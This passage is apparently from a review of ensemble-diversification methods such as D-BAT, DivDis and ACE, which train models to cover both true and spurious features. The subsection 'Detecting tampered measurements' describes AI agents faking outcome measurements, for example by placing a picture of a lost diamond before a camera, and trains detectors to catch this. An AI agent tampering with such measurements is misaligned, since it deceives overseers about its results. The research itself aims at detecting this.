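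Their theory explains the gain as a vote among features. Suppose two networks share no features, and each combines two reliable features with three spurious ones. In a single network, the three spurious features outvote the two reliable ones if they all point to the same wrong class. The combined model has four reliable features, so typically at least five of its six spurious features must point to the same wrong class to outvote them. If each spurious feature independently has a 0.3 probability of pointing to a particular wrong class, this happens 2.7% of the time in the single network and 1.1% of the time in the combined model.

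Lin and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 32 added colour patches. Every patch correlated perfectly with the digit's label in training, but the correlation fell to $1 - p$ in testing. They trained two networks that differed only in their initial weights.

| Value of $p$ | Network 1 | Network 2 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
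| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

Each network had learned some of the patches, and together they used more than either did alone. When Lin and colleagues used a single spurious feature instead of 32, both networks learned it, and combining the networks helped little.

The two networks together covered more of the patches than one network did, but the low accuracy shows that neither relied mainly on the shape of the digit, which still indicated the right answer at every value of $p$.

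### How much simpler one feature is

In the experiments where networks with different seeds learned different features, the planted features were equally simple. This was true of the 5-slab features, the colour patches and Allen-Zhu and Li's pairs of features, so small differences in the starting weights could determine what a network learned. When one feature was much simpler than the rest, networks learned it with almost every seed. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly note that the seed determines which features a network learns in their theory because the features are symmetric, whereas the learning rate determined this in earlier work on asymmetric features.

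A toy model shows how fast coverage can fall between these extremes. Suppose a network learns whichever of two features gets ahead early in training, and each seed gives each feature a random head start with a standard deviation of 1. If the features are otherwise equal, five members are enough for a 95% chance that at least one learns a given feature. If one feature also has a fixed lead of 2, the same chance of finding the other takes 37 members, and with a lead of 3 it takes 176.

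Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. If so, ensembles are least likely to help with spurious features, which is where people most want them to. For example, if the background of a photograph is much easier to learn than the shape of the animal, several networks may all learn the background. As with the colour patches, the ensemble can also look diverse because its members use different parts of the background, even though none of them has learned to recognise the animal.

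### Which features networks prefer

Counting linear pieces works for slabs but not for properties like colour and texture, so other researchers have directly measured which features networks rely on. In *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used stylised images with controlled colour, shape and texture. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, training can increase a network's reliance on relevant features that could already be partly decoded before training. The features that can be decoded at that stage probably depend more on the network's architecture than on its seed, which would help explain why networks trained from different seeds rely on the same features.

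In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks tended to rely on colour in drawings of simple shapes and on ethnicity in photographs of faces. The researchers also found that far more weight settings rely on these cues than on the others, so a random starting point is more likely to lead to one of them.

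The strength of a feature in the input matters as well as its complexity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with two inputs, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$. The first is the intended feature and always matches the label $y$. The second is a spurious feature, where $a$ matches $y$ with probability $\alpha$. Experiments on synthetic data confirmed that the learned behaviour changes when

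$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

beyond which the spurious feature dominates. If the weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the first gradient steps on the two weights. A spurious feature that is twice as strong as the intended one dominates if it matches the label more than 75% of the time. With complete correlation, $\alpha = 1$, the stronger feature dominates.

The optimiser can also change which feature a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the updates to a weight matrix similar in size across directions. The training images were digits with an added pixel as a spurious feature. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent favoured the digit and performed better than Muon. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent favoured the pixel, while Muon learned both features together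 and performed better. Shah and colleagues had found no effect from switching between gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp, but they compared features of very unequal simplicity. An ensemble that mixes optimisers might therefore cover more features when neither feature is overwhelmingly dominant.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) relates the preference to the amount of training data. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a description of the rule plus corrections for its errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, so that corrections take about 0.29 bits per example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and makes no errors. The complex rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more than about 3,100 examples. But if both rules fit every training example, neither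 needs corrections, and the simple one remains shorter however many examples there are. On this account, more data of the same kind would not lead an ensemble to cover the complex feature.

In Shah and colleagues' tests on features of unequal simplicity, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used the linear feature, and a small change to the input that made one network misclassify it also made the others misclassify it. But architecture can affect how much networks trained from different seeds differ. In the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues with added pixels that matched the label, ensembling helped convolutional networks but not fully connected ones.

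Networks do use complex features when the simple one is not enough. Du (*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, 2023) made a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit 1 always appears with either an automobile or a cat, and the photograph determines the label. The trained network used the digit to narrow down the options and the photograph to choose between them. When Du combined digits and photographs freely, the network classified 99.7% of images with a 1 as automobiles or cats, and it classified 99% of the dogs among them as cats. It could distinguish animals from vehicles, but it still followed the digit when choosing between a cat and a dog.

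Du also tested whether such a network contained the information needed for a better classifier. Retraining only its last layer, on data where digits and photographs varied independently, raised its accuracy from 49% to 68%. A network trained on photographs alone reached 88%. The first network's last layer probably lacked some of the information needed to classify photographs, so retraining that layer in each member may not make up for features that the whole ensemble failed to learn.

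### Features that nobody planted

The protocol measures coverage only of the features that the experimenter thought to plant. In the pictures of circles and squares, she might overlook the length of the outline or the brightness of the corners, either of which could separate the classes. Networks can also combine features in ways that she doesn't record. If three networks each follow a different one of three planted features, the ensemble has complete coverage by this measure, but it contains only three of the 64 rules consistent with the training data.

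*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias rely on carefully controlled datasets. Du warns that the extreme pattern in such data may be hard to observe in practice. The experiments show that an ensemble can miss a perfectly predictive feature, but they don't show how often this happens on ordinary data.

Morwani and colleagues partly avoid the problem for networks with one hidden layer. They look for a small number of directions in the input that account for the network's output. They then combine the part of one input that lies along those directions with the remaining part of another. If the output is the same as for the first input, the network ignores the remaining part. They also train a new network on the remaining parts alone. If it is accurate, the original network has ignored predictive information.

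In ordinary photographs of objects and in a set of photographs of land birds and water birds, the method found predictive information that the network had not used. It can detect that a network has missed something without anyone naming the feature in advance. But the unused part of the input may contain one more predictive feature or hundreds, so the method does not give the total number of features needed to calculate coverage.

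## Experiments that train networks to disagree

When one planted feature was much simpler than the others, almost every seed led to it. To find the others, several research groups train every member to fit the labelled data and also penalise members for being alike:

$$\sum_m L_{\text{fit}}(f_m) + \lambda \sum_{m<j} L_{\text{alike}}(f_m, f_j).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Most methods compute the penalty on unlabelled inputs whose features point to different labels, such as photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass.

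Rosenfeld and Garg trained a critic only to estimate another classifier's error. The methods below instead train an ensemble of networks to disagree with one another. After training, the user chooses between them, usually with a few labelled inputs on which their predictions differ.

### Gradients at right angles

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, need no unlabelled inputs. They compare members by their input gradients, which measure how a classifier's top score responds to a small change in each part of the input. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$, the penalty at a training input $h$ is the dot product

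$$\delta(h) = \nabla_h g_1(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2(h).$$

Suppose the input has two coordinates, one for a digit and one for a photograph. Two classifiers that use only the digit might both have the gradient $(2, 0)$, which gives a penalty of 4. If one of them used only the photograph instead, with gradient $(0, 1)$, the penalty would be zero.

The gradients matter because they determine predictions close to the training data. If $h$ is near a training input $h_0$, then

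$$g(h) \approx g(h_0) + (h - h_0) \cdot \nabla_h g(h_0).$$

The training labels fix the first term, so all members agree on it. The penalty makes the second term differ between members, so their predictions diverge as $h$ moves away from $h_0$. All members train in parallel from different starting weights. To save computation, they can share a feature extractor, a large network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and differ only in the small classifiers on top.

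The main experiment extends the MNIST-CIFAR images to four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the training data, each block alone is enough to predict the label. Each test set keeps one block informative and randomises the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection. Teney and colleagues picked that network separately for each test set, using the test labels.

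| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only this block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

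The networks trained without the penalty used only the digit. With the penalty, each network tended to do well on one test set, and for each of the four blocks, every collection of 32 networks included some that used it. More of them used the digit or the clothing than the other two blocks, so the penalty weakened the simplicity bias but did not remove it.

Gains on more natural images were smaller. One dataset shows people doing six activities, with the usual places changed at test time, such as climbing on ice instead of rock. The best of 64 networks reached 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Another dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, with one style held out for testing. The best network's average accuracy was 84.2% with the penalty and 82.9% without it. Picking the best of 64 on the test set could favor networks that were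 merely lucky, so Teney and colleagues also used the networks they had picked on paintings to detect horses and people in another dataset. The AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.80, which suggests the gain was real.

The penalty can also fall without the classifiers learning any new feature. Two classifiers that look at different strokes of the same digit have gradients at right angles, although both follow the digit. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) found this kind of problem in *Agree to Disagree* when they applied the gradient penalty to pairs of classifiers on images that join two digits. At settings that kept accuracy high, the penalty barely improved the classifiers' use of the harder digit. They acknowledge that a larger collection of classifiers might have done better.

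### Heads with independent predictions

Lee and colleagues compare predictions directly. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Each head learns the labelled data. On a batch of unlabelled inputs, the method also estimates how often each pair of labels occurs together across two heads and penalises their mutual information:

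$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Here the mutual information is between the labels of two heads across many inputs, not between the label and the choice of member on one input. It is zero when knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose it over plain disagreement because a head could disagree with another on every unlabelled input by using the same feature and reversing the answer. Such a pair has the highest possible mutual information, the same as two identical heads.

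A head that gives every unlabelled input the same label would also have zero mutual information with the others. A third term therefore keeps each label's share of a head's predictions close to an assumed value, such as its share of the labelled data. All the heads train together on the sum of the three terms.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on those labels. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, but on MNIST-CIFAR one was enough to choose between two heads. A heat map of a training image also showed that one head used the digit and the other the photograph, so a person who knew which mattered could choose without new labels.

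Waterbirds is a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water and land. Lee and colleagues made bird and background perfectly correlated in training by keeping only the images in which they match. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where a classifier that used only the background would score close to zero.

| Two members, Waterbirds with complete correlation | Worst-group accuracy |
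|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble because neither member was a good bird classifier. DivDis did train a good bird classifier, which could then be identified using the labels. The gradient penalty's low score comes from Lee and colleagues' own version, which had two members, far fewer than Teney and colleagues used.

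On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy when only the photograph determined the label, while ordinary training stayed at chance. Lee and colleagues measured function coverage more directly by training 20 linear heads on points in a plane that many straight lines could separate. The heads' boundaries spread across the whole range of lines consistent with the data. When the points had three coordinates, separately trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of them, much like the linear ensembles that converge to a majority rule.

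### Contradicting the earlier networks

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains separate networks in sequence. The first trains normally. The second must fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled inputs. If the networks give label 1 probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

$$A = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the two networks disagree if each draws its label at random from its predicted probabilities. The first network stays fixed while the second trains. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both at once, but this was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complex classifiers. Training in sequence keeps the simplest classifier, which may be the right one.

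The method provably finds the missing feature in a simple case. Two binary features both equal the label in the training data, the first network follows one of them, and the unlabelled inputs contain only the two patterns in which the features differ. To disagree with the first network on both patterns, the second network must follow the other feature.

With three features, this argument no longer identifies a single feature. A network that contradicts a colour classifier on every mixed pattern follows neither shape nor texture, because it contradicts colour even where colour agrees with one of them. Training more than two networks in sequence raises another difficulty when there are only two labels. If the first two networks confidently contradict each other on an input, a third network that gives label 1 probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ for agreeing with one and $-\log p$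 for agreeing with the other. The total is lowest at $p = 1/2$, so the penalty favours an uncertain prediction over a third rule.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested pairs of networks on six datasets. In three of them, a digit's shape is completely correlated with its colour, with a picture of clothing joined to it, or with a photograph of a vehicle joined to it. Two others are Office-Home, which shows household objects in several styles, and Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals that a classifier must check for tumours. The unlabelled inputs came either from the test distribution or from a different one. For the digits joined to vehicles, for example, the different distribution replaced the vehicles with photographs of frogs, cats and other objects.

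| Dataset | Ordinary | D-BAT, unlabelled test inputs | Ordinary, second setting | D-BAT, different unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
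| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Each figure is for whichever of two networks did better on validation data. For the first three datasets, the misleading feature was randomised in the validation images, so the choice used labels that the training data lacked. The gain on tumours is notable because nobody planted a misleading feature in those images. DivDis did similarly well on the same task, scoring 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. On Office-Home, a single D-BAT network gained almost nothing, possibly because ordinary training had already found the useful features or because the unlabelled images did not separate them.

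Another experiment bears on region coverage. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of photographs, used five other classes as the unlabelled data, and then tested the ensembles on photographs from CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble often gave its predicted class a probability above 0.9, although the photographs were unlike its training data. The D-BAT ensemble gave its predicted class a probability below 0.7 for most of the photographs. Its accuracy on the original classes was slightly lower, at 91.2% compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

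### Disagreeing only where disagreement is likely

D-BAT penalises agreement on every unlabelled input, including a cow on grass, which both an animal classifier and a background classifier should call a cow. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to only some of the inputs. The user gives a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the features conflict. ACE then selects the inputs on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them.

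For two heads there are two ways to disagree. Let $T_{10}$ contain the $k$ inputs with the highest values of $p_1(1-p_2)$, and let $T_{01}$ contain the $k$ with the highest values of $(1-p_1)p_2$. The loss on unlabelled data is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\log p_1 - \log(1-p_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\log(1-p_1) - \log p_2\big].$$

With $N$ unlabelled inputs and a lower bound of $r$, the standard version sets $k = rN/2$. It selects the inputs again in every batch and trains both heads at once. The bound rises gradually from zero to $r$ so that unreliable early predictions don't commit the heads to poor choices.

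ACE amplifies small differences that already exist between the heads. The confident targets also push each head's decision boundary away from the selected inputs and into regions with little data. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie in such regions. If they do, this push would favour clean features over mixtures.

An example with four unlabelled photographs shows how the losses differ. Two classifiers that are still uncertain give these probabilities of "cow":

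| Photograph | First | Second | Chance they disagree | D-BAT penalty | ACE target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 | none |
| Cow on sand | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | cow, camel |
| Camel on grass | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.65 | camel, cow |
| Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.35 | none |

For the cow on sand, the chance of disagreement is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$, so the D-BAT penalty is $-\ln 0.54 = 0.62$. The average penalty over the four photographs is 1.08. The largest terms come from the cow on grass and the camel on sand, where the classifiers correctly agree. Only the loss on the labelled photographs stops D-BAT from reversing one of these answers. This is one reason Pagliardini and colleagues needed to tune the penalty's weight, which ranged from one millionth to 1.

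With a lower bound of 0.5, ACE selects one photo for each kind of disagreement. The photo of the cow on sand has the highest value of $p_1(1-p_2)$, at 0.42, and the photo of the camel on grass has the highest value of $(1-p_1)p_2$, at 0.36. ACE therefore trains the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel" for the cow photo, and does the reverse for the camel photo. The loss is $0.87 + 1.02 = 1.89$, and the other two photos contribute nothing to it.

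Now suppose the first classifier learns to follow the animal and the second learns to follow the background, each with 99% confidence. The ACE loss falls to 0.04. The average D-BAT penalty rises to 1.97, because the classifiers now agree more confidently on the cow on grass and the camel on sand. The DivDis penalty falls from 0.03 to zero, because the two features are independent across these four photographs. The comparison would change with a different mixture of photographs.

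Daniels and colleagues tested two heads on six image and text datasets with completely correlated features. ACE's advantage over earlier methods on these datasets depended on how closely the assumed bound matched the true mix rate. They also used the original Waterbirds data, in which 5% of the training birds appear on the wrong background. With a bound of 0.5, ACE classified 92.8% of birds correctly, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.1% to 70.9%. Accuracy at classifying the background rose from 63.1% to 90.7%, so the two heads had largely separated the two features. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which head to score on which feature.

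Two of the six authors work for Aligned AI, a company that partly funded the research, and a footnote marks ACE as patent pending. These authors have a commercial interest in the method, so independent tests would carry more weight.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem in supervising AI agents. If people judge an agent's work by several measurements of the outcome, the measurements could look good when the outcome is bad. For example, an agent that lost a diamond from a vault might place a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

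The labelled data come from a trusted setting in which nobody tampers, so a good outcome and good measurements always occur together, and a detector could learn either one. In about 10% of the unlabelled cases, tampering makes the measurements good when the outcome is bad. The reverse never occurs, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. ACE therefore trains one head to answer "bad" and the other to answer "good" on the selected inputs, and uses the first head as the detector.

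On two benchmark datasets with small language models, ACE outperformed DivDis, and both outperformed two simple baselines that did not train for disagreement. The best method was a probe that learned to recognise conflicts between measurements, a sign of failed tampering. It reached AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe's AUC on the dataset about a diamond in a vault but was clearly behind on the other, a set of generated stories.

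ACE treats the measurements as one combined signal, so it does not need any of them to conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this could help against an agent skilled enough never to leave traces of failed tampering, but they did not test such an agent.

### Generating the inputs on which to disagree

Unlabelled inputs that separate the features can be hard to collect, so Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate them in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. Their method, DiffDiv, trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images step by step. The features are completely correlated in the training images, but a partly trained diffusion model still produces some new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in training.

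Early in training, the model produces many new combinations but poor images. Later it produces recognisable images that still include new combinations. Eventually it reproduces the training data so closely that new combinations become rare. Scimeca and colleagues stopped training in the middle period and used 3,000 generated images to train ensembles of 100 networks. They tried five penalties, including the mutual information penalty from DivDis and one based on the distance between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average.

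Without a penalty for agreement, all 100 networks relied most on the easiest feature, which was colour in drawings of shapes, ethnicity in one set of faces and pale skin in another. With generated images, the best penalty for each dataset led 11%, 23% and 9% of the networks, respectively, to rely most on another feature. With real images that combined the features in new ways, the shares were 16%, 38% and 14%.

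These shares overstate the gain in coverage. Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to the feature on which it had the highest test accuracy, even if that accuracy was low. Many networks also fitted the original task worse, and a network that no longer fits the labelled data does not add to coverage of the consistent functions. For pale skin, the penalty that gave the 9% share reduced average validation accuracy from 85.7% to 65.0%, while the mutual information penalty preserved accuracy but moved none of the networks to another feature.

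*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to penalise agreement on hard examples from the training data itself, once the ensemble has trained enough for its mistakes to be informative. To save computation, the method compares only a random pair of members at a time. When features are completely correlated in the training data, no training example separates them, so hard examples can reveal only other differences between the members.

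Large image generators can supply combinations of features that the training set lacks, because they have learned from much more varied images. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) find a text token that captures an object's relevant features, generate images of the object without the usual correlation, and retrain a classifier on them. The method produces a single improved classifier and requires choosing in advance which feature should count, whereas a diverse ensemble leaves that choice until later.

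### Functions that ordinary training could have found

The experiments on four-block images show that the ordinary ensembles missed functions that their networks could represent and gradient descent could find. The penalised networks had the same architecture, trained on the same labelled images and also started from random weights. In all five repetitions, they found the other features, such as the house number and the clothing, even though the images also contained an easy digit.

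Teney and colleagues trained 32 ordinary networks in each of the five repetitions, and all 160 used only the digit. If each run had more than about a 1.9% chance of finding one of the other features, there would have been a more than 95% chance that at least one of the 160 found it. The result therefore suggests that the chance per run is at most about 1.9%. An ensemble of five would then miss that feature at least 91% of the time, so adding a few more seeds would help little.

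DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use unlabelled inputs that show which combinations of features matter, which an ordinary ensemble doesn't receive. This makes the comparison unfair as a test of training methods, but it is still valid evidence about coverage. As long as the new members fit the same labelled data, they are consistent functions that the ordinary ensemble missed, however they were found.

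## Tests of where disagreement training fails

D-BAT trains its second network to contradict the first on every unlabelled input, while DivDis trains its heads to give statistically independent answers. Neither goal suits every set of unlabelled inputs. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods with different unlabelled data, network types and numbers of members. They assumed the user could always pick the best member, so a low score means no member had learned the intended rule.

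### Two rules in a square

The simplest task uses points in a square centred on the origin. The true rule outputs 1 to the right of the vertical axis, and the spurious rule outputs 1 below the horizontal axis. The training examples all lie in the upper-left quadrant, where both rules output 0, or the lower-right quadrant, where both output 1. The rules conflict in the other two quadrants. The hypothesis class contains every straight boundary through the centre, but only boundaries that run through the two conflict quadrants or along an axis can fit the training data.

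Suppose the first network has learned the spurious rule. At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabelled points lie in the conflict quadrants. A tilted boundary that fits the training data cuts through those quadrants, so it agrees with the first network on some of the points. Only the vertical boundary, which is the true rule, contradicts the first network on all of them, so D-BAT finds it. DivDis instead looks for a rule that contradicts the first network on half the points, which the diagonal boundary does by cutting each conflict quadrant in half.

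At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabelled points fill the whole square. The true rule now contradicts the first network on exactly half of them, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT needs a rule that also contradicts the first network in the training quadrants. The only such rule is the spurious rule with its answers reversed, and it gets every training example wrong.

The table gives the results for points spread evenly over the square.

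| Mix rate | Method | Second rule | Accuracy | Members disagree where the rules conflict | Members disagree where the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D-BAT | True rule | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | DivDis | Diagonal | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | D-BAT | Spurious rule reversed | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | DivDis | True rule | 100% | 100% | 0% |

For a mix rate $m$ between these values, the DivDis rule disagrees with the first network on a fraction $1/(2m)$ of the conflicting points. At $m = 0.75$, this fraction is two thirds, and the boundary lies 56° from the horizontal.

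The proof assumes that the classifiers give all-or-nothing outputs and that DivDis trains its heads one at a time. Benoit and colleagues then trained ordinary linear classifiers and small ReLU networks on the task and saw the same pattern. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, the D-BAT networks misclassified some of the training data, so they were no longer consistent with it.

The pattern also appeared on images that join a digit to a vehicle or a piece of clothing. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other mix rates. Choosing the best penalty weight for each mix rate did not eliminate the drop.

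The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the spurious feature. When the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT's accuracy dropped from 84.6% to 82.8% and DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Removing all conflicting photographs mattered more, lowering accuracy to 74.6% for D-BAT and 73.2% for DivDis.

### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues also tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, these five show how much the worst-group accuracy varied. (A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches.)

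| Network | Pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer | Labelled images | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer | Filling in hidden patches | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Matching altered copies of images | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

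The best network beat the second best by 10 points with D-BAT and 21 with DivDis. The top two networks under DivDis did about equally well with ordinary training, so the 21-point gap between them comes from disagreement training. On Office-Home, the gaps were 17 and 15 points, but the best network already led by 15 points with ordinary training. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, did not predict which network would do best on either dataset.

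A further test helps explain why the network matters. Benoit and colleagues took the functions that the two methods had found on Waterbirds without pretraining, used them to label images, and trained new networks on those labels from different seeds. The new networks agreed with each other on about 90% of unseen images, compared with 84% for networks trained on the true labels and 55% for networks trained on random labels. Disagreement training had therefore found regular functions that networks learn easily. But these functions, though consistent with the training data, classified fewer than 30% of the birds in the worst group correctly, so the ensemble still lacked the function that a person would want.

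The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and treated this split as the true rule. They also found two artificial rules, one easier for a fully connected network to learn and the other easier for a ResNet. They trained the networks only on images where all three rules agree, so each network would first learn the artificial rule that was easier for it.

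They then ran D-BAT with two unlabelled sets. In one, the true rule conflicts with the fully connected network's rule on every example and with the ResNet's rule on half of them. In the other, the rates are swapped.

| Rule that always conflicts with the true rule | Fully connected network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

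D-BAT succeeded when its first network had learned the rule that always conflicts with the true one, and did little better than chance otherwise. The relevant mix rate therefore depends on both the data and what the first network learns. Benoit and colleagues compare their construction to an adversarial attack, so it shows that such reversals are possible but not how often they occur. When they repeated it with a vision transformer and a ResNet, each network again did better on its favourable set, but the transformer still reached 68.1% on the other set.

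### Adding more members

In tests by Benoit and colleagues, adding members to D-BAT and DivDis ensembles did not improve the best member, although Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT to spread an ensemble over the whole space of possible solutions. The tests used the second-best network for each method and dataset, which left room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% in ensembles of two to five members, and the third, fourth and fifth members each scored about 45%. The best DivDis head scored 49.4% in a pair and 48.4% in a group of five, and on Office-Home its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 53.1%.

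DivDis did worse on Waterbirds with 64 heads than with a few. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the penalty on similar heads becomes hard to optimise because it averages over all pairs. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads barely change the average. They suggest penalising only the most similar pair instead.

With only two labels, a third D-BAT member cannot disagree with both of the first two if they already disagree with each other, and at most 60% of the pairs among five members can disagree on an input. This limit doesn't explain the results on Office-Home, which has 65 classes. There, a third D-BAT member added less than one point and the next two added nothing.

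These results are evidence against the idea that coverage grows steadily with the number of members. They don't measure coverage directly, because a new member may fit the training data in a way that no existing member does and still classify birds badly. Adding members did help when Teney and colleagues used their gradient penalty, but in that experiment each useful feature was a separate part of the image.

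### Stating a lower bound on the mix rate

ACE replaces the fixed assumptions of D-BAT and DivDis with a user-chosen lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues argue that a good loss should be at its minimum when each head follows a different one of the two features. They prove that D-BAT's penalty meets this condition only at a mix rate of 1, and DivDis's penalty only when the features are independent on the unlabelled data. ACE meets it whenever the chosen bound is no higher than the true rate for each kind of conflict.

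Features can be independent at mix rates other than 0.5. In the tested version of the face photographs, which has far more dark-haired women than blond men, they are independent at 0.75. Meeting the condition is also not enough to find the features. Ordinary training meets it trivially, because its loss ignores the unlabelled inputs.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, and measured how accurately the two heads matched the two features. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, which supports the findings of Benoit and colleagues. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and lost accuracy as the mix rate rose.

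If the bound is too high, the heads must disagree on inputs where the features agree. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a true mix rate of 0.1, the features conflict on 100 inputs. A bound of 0.5 requires the heads to disagree on 500, so at least 400 of those disagreements would be wrong. A bound that is too low is still valid, but the heads can satisfy it without separating the features. For example, if the features conflict on every input and the bound is 0.1, the heads need to differ on only a tenth of the inputs.

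Raising the bound gradually during training made a bound of 0.5 much less harmful at low mix rates. Daniels and colleagues also propose estimating the mix rate by training with many bounds and choosing the highest one before validation loss rises sharply. This signal was very strong on artificial images and moderate on real photographs. But they chose the cut-off using the true mix rates and test results, which a user wouldn't have, and they call it somewhat ad hoc.

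The comparison is less informative about D-BAT. D-BAT needs a separate network for each ensemble member, so Daniels and colleagues gave each network half the batch size and half the training passes. D-BAT's median result was low at every mix rate. They attribute this to datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other, which leads the first network to mix the two.

A test on the original Waterbirds data supports this explanation. D-BAT classified only 60.2% of the birds correctly, far fewer than ordinary training did, but reached 89.6% when one classifier learned from background labels instead. DivDis reached 91.0% without such labels, within two points of ACE. ACE's main advantage over DivDis was therefore in classifying the background.

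### Artificial disagreement

Daniels and colleagues call disagreement artificial when it occurs on inputs where the features agree, such as a cow on grass. A function consistent with the training data may well label that cow a camel, but a user who wants warnings about doubtful inputs would treat the disagreement as a false alarm.

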